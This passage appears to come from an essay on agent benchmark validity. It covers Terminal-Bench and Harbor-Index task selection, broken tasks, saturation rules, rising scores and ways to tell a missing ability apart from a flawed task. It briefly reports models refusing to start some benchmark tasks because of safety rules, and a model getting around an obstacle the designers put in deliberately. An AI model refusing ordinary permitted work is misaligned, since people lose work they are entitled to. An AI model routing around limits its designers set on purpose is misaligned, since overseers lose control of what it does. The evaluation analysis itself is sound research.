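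Luck also affects the selection. If the model has an 80% chance of passing any sound task on each attempt, and the designer keeps whatever it failed on one attempt, its score on the selected tasks is zero by construction. On a second attempt, it would pass about 152 of the 240, or 63%. The baseline has to come from new attempts, not the ones the designer used to choose the tasks.

#### Harbor-Index

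Terminal-Bench's Harbor-Index started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. It ran three leading models on every task, each in two harnesses and three times per harness, for a total of 18 attempts per task. It kept the tasks on which at most 6 of the 18 attempts succeeded, which left 1,311. Making many attempts reduces the effect of luck, and using several models avoids building a benchmark around one model's weaknesses.

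Next, a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked each task and the attempts at it for clerical difficulty and for tests that required something the instructions didn't mention. Only 307 tasks passed. Human reviewers then rejected about a third of the hardest of these as broken. In one, a simulator never triggered the events the task depended on, so every attempt timed out.

That third probably understates the problem, because the automatic audit had already removed 1,004 tasks. If all of those removals were right, and the reviewers' third refers to the 307, then about 84% of the tasks that the models mostly failed were broken or hard only in a clerical way. The real figure is likely to be lower, because Gemini was stricter than a stronger model when the developers compared the two on 74 tasks, so it may have removed some good tasks.

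The reviewers picked 100 tasks, repaired what they could and ended with 82. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, passes 25.6% of them. A model judged all 1,414 attempts behind the published results and agreed with about 97% of the scorers' verdicts. It found only 9 false passes, but because agents passed just 143 times, those made up about 6% of the successes.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows the same effect. OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed and found faults in 59.4% of them.

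### How long Terminal-Bench stayed hard

A benchmark's low baseline can rise over time. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best agents scored under 65% on version 2.0 of the benchmark. By September 2026, the top score on the repaired version 2.1 was 87.4%. Part of the increase comes from the repairs, which alone raised the score of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 12.1 points (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

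Version 3.0 came out in July 2026 with 74 new tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 34.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 33.8%. These are overall scores in full commercial harnesses, while Lu's target applies to each facet in a minimal harness, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, every overall score was below 40%.

Version 3.0 also separated some models better than version 2.1 did. Terminal-Bench points out that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on 2.1 (83.8% and 78.9%) and 12.7 points apart on 3.0 (33.8% and 21.1%). The new tasks still seem to bring out a larger difference between the two when we compare passes per failure, which allows for the way scores bunch together near a ceiling. On 2.1, Fable 5 had 5.2 passes for every failure and Opus 4.8 had 3.7, so Fable 5 had 1.4 times as many. On 3.0 the figures were 0.51 and 0.27, or 1.9 times as many.

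Low baseline success doesn't separate every pair of models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra were half a point apart on the old version of the benchmark and 0.3 points apart on the new one. A low baseline leaves room for models' scores to differ, but two models may be equally good.

The low score did not last. On 23 July 2026, the data company Scale AI, which had contributed more tasks than any other organisation, announced Terminal-Bench 3.0 as a benchmark on which the best models solved less than 40% of tasks. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which later scored 42.7%. At release, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reported that Opus 5 had more than doubled Opus 4.8's result on Frontier-Bench, the original name of version 3.0.

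#### Version 4.0 and the rule for saturated tasks

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, has 66 tasks. The maintainers had removed eight: two because they were saturated, two because models refused to do them, two because solutions had become public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Terminal-Bench defines a task as saturated when every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five.

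This is a very cautious rule. A model that passes a task 95% of the time will pass all five attempts only 77% of the time. If six models all have that success rate, the chance that all of them pass every attempt is about 21%. The rule also covers the small, cheap models in each family, so the strongest models could pass nearly every task while the maintainers had no reason to remove any tasks. That suits a leaderboard meant to compare models of all sizes, where a task that only the small models fail is still useful. Lu's 40% ceiling applies to the strongest model and would require changes much sooner.

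The new version also changed the scores of old models. Fable 5 went from 33.8% on version 3.0, equivalent to 25 of 74 tasks, to 44.5% on 4.0. Removing eight tasks could have raised its score to at most 37.9% (25 of 66), and only if it had failed all eight. The rest of the increase must come from the repaired tasks, the longer time limits, chance or different settings. Some of the difficulty of version 3.0 therefore probably didn't reflect the model's ability.

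Version 4.0 never met the 40% target, since Opus 5, which was already out when version 4.0 was released, scores 53.9% on it. By October, Opus 5.5 led with 64.8%. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Version 4.1 is now out, with the same 66 tasks and updated scorers.

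The science benchmark changed even faster. Its top score was 30.0% at release in late August, and 68.1% by October, when GPT-6 Astra led.

These two cases suggest that a baseline under 40% can last anywhere from a day to a few weeks, so a benchmark that meets the 40% target on one date may miss it soon after. That is no sign of bad design, because scores on a benchmark that tracks an ability should rise as models gain that ability. More worryingly, scores could also rise because developers trained on the tasks, and the two public solutions in version 3.0 show that answers do leak. Running the same models on new tasks by the same experts would help to distinguish gains in ability from the effects of training on the tasks.

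Lu advises adding an obstacle whenever a facet becomes too easy. This keeps the benchmark useful for comparing new models, but if the designer always resets the baseline to 35%, the published score will stay at 35% even as agents get much better. To measure progress, someone has to keep running an old version alongside the new one. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes version numbers that let maintainers reuse results on unchanged tasks, so this takes fewer runs.

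### From three targets to a missing ability

Suppose a benchmark meets all three targets. It is tempting to reason like this:

1. The oracle passes, so each task can be done.
2. The scorer judges every attempt correctly.
3. A strong model fails most of the tasks.
4. Therefore, the model lacks the ability that the tasks are meant to test.

An invented task shows that this doesn't follow. An agent has to open a lock with a secret four-digit code. It gets one guess, and the environment contains no hints. The designer says the task tests investigative skill.

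A task can meet all three targets without measuring any skill. Suppose an agent gets one attempt to open a lock that has 10,000 possible codes. The oracle enters the correct code, so it passes every time. The scorer checks whether the lock is open and is never wrong. A model has to guess the code, so it passes 0.01% of the time.

A score so close to zero might make the designer suspicious, but the designer can easily raise it by allowing more guesses. With 3,900 guesses instead of one, any model that can write a short loop will pass 39% of the time, which looks like the score on a well-calibrated hard benchmark. The only visible sign of a problem is that all competent models score about the same, whereas they would probably differ on a real test of skill.

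Tracing where the oracle gets each value would expose the secret code at once. Lu would reject the task too, since Lu writes that success should require "the intended capability". But that condition doesn't follow from the three targets, and none of their percentages measures it.

The argument also depends on the premise that an agent with the target ability would usually pass the task under these conditions. This is the half of task validity that matters when a model scores low, because without it a low score is not good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

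The strength of the inference can be put in numbers. Let a be the pass rate of agents that have the ability, and b the pass rate of agents that don't. A failure is then

(1 − b) / (1 − a)

times as likely from an agent without the ability as from an agent with it. If a is 90% and b is 10%, the ratio is 9, and a single failure is good evidence that the ability is missing. For the secret code, a and b are equal, so the ratio is 1 and a failure is evidence of nothing. If a task is sound but so unforgiving that even able agents pass only 40% of the time, and b is 5%, the ratio is about 1.6.

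A designer can't work out *a* from the three targets. The oracle passes 100% of the time, but it starts with the solution, so its pass rate doesn't show how often an agent with the ability would pass.

Real benchmarks contain many failures that have little to do with the ability being tested. For example, a model may be unable to read a chart because its harness is text-only, or it may refuse to start a task because of a safety rule, as happened with two tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0. These failures lower the baseline, but the oracle still passes because it doesn't need to see the chart and has no safety rules.

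### What could support the missing premise

#### People who see only what the agent sees

The most direct way to estimate a is to have people with the ability try the task without the solution. Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts could pass the task themselves, and revising it if they couldn't. On the secret code task, experts would do no better than anyone else, so the designer would have to explain what the task tests.

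We can estimate b by also testing people who lack the ability. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, is an example, although it tests answers rather than agents. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with doctorates get 65% right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with access to the web. The ratio for a single wrong answer is only 0.66 / 0.35, or about 1.9, because experts often get these questions wrong too. One failure is therefore weak evidence that somebody lacks the expertise, and it takes many questions to show it.

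People are an imperfect substitute for models. They can see a diagram that the harness doesn't pass to the model, and they may spend two days on a task that a model must finish in three hours. For a fair comparison, they need the same tools and limits as the agent. Even then, their success proves only that the ability being tested is enough for a person, who also uses other abilities without noticing.

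#### Reading the failures

Transcripts can show whether a model failed for the expected reason. Terminal-Bench's judge found 1,232 honest failures on Harbor-Index. The agent came close in 361 of them and was far off in 427. In the other 444, more than a third, it ran out of time or tokens without submitting anything a scorer could grade.

The time limits make many of those 444 hard to interpret. The designers set most limits at 1.2 to 1.5 times what the fastest of three leading models needed. Open-weight models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run, took no more steps than the leaders, but each step took longer, and some ran out of time on up to 46% of tasks. The limits are defensible because speed matters to users. But a designer who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem should rerun the timed-out tasks with more time before counting them as evidence that it can't.

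Scale AI reviewed agents' failures on its tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0. Some agents found a correct solution, then reasoned their way to a simpler one that fitted slightly worse. Others chose a generic method where the physics of the problem called for a specialised one. A test of scientific judgement should ideally produce failures like these. Scale doesn't say how common they were, and it sells this kind of data.

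Reading failed attempts to learn why they failed is also less reliable than it sounds. The Harbor-Index team had six reviewers sort 200 attempts into 18 kinds of failure, which took about 66 hours. The reviewers disagreed so much that the team gave up on fixed categories. About 30% of the tasks needed expert knowledge just to understand the instructions, and many attempts went wrong in several ways.

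The team proposes an experiment instead. A judge suggests why the agent failed, someone gives the agent a hint that addresses only that problem, and the agent tries again. If the judge correctly blames a failure on an overlooked configuration file, a hint to read the file should lead to a pass. The hint would have to be narrow, since one that contains the answer would turn almost any failure into a pass. The team hasn't run the experiment yet because of the cost.

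#### A matched task without the critical demand

A designer can also change the task instead of helping the agent. Lu's installation task is meant to test whether an agent respects a refusal and finds another way. In a matched version, the approval request succeeds, and the tools, instructions, test run and final report stay the same. An agent that handles everything except refusals should pass the matched version and fail the original.

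Suppose a model passes 7 of 20 original tasks and 18 of the 20 matched ones. Then it passes only the matched version in at least 11 pairs, and only the original in at most 2. If the refusal made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Twenty tasks could only place the pass rate roughly between 20% and 60%, but they are enough to show that the refusal causes many of the failures, because each task is compared with its own matched version. If the model instead passed 8 of the matched tasks, the refusal would explain almost none of the failures, and the designer would have to look for the cause in what both versions share.

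A task from Frontier-Bench, as version 3.0 was first called, shows where a matched version would be useful. The agent gets a drawing of a machine part and has to write code that rebuilds the part in three dimensions, but the designers deliberately gave it no way to view the drawing. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 wrote its own program to extract the shapes from the raw pixels and solved the task repeatedly, while no competing model with the same setup solved it in five attempts. The other models may still be good at modelling machine parts. If they passed a matched version that let them view the drawing, that would suggest they lacked the ability Opus 5 showed, which was to get around an obstacle that most agents assume they can't get past.

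The secret code example shows why a matched task isn't enough by itself. In a matched version, the code is in a file that the agent can open, and every model passes. The comparison correctly shows that the models failed the original task because the code was hidden. But it can't show that finding the code is an ability. Only a solver who finds the code without being told it could show that.
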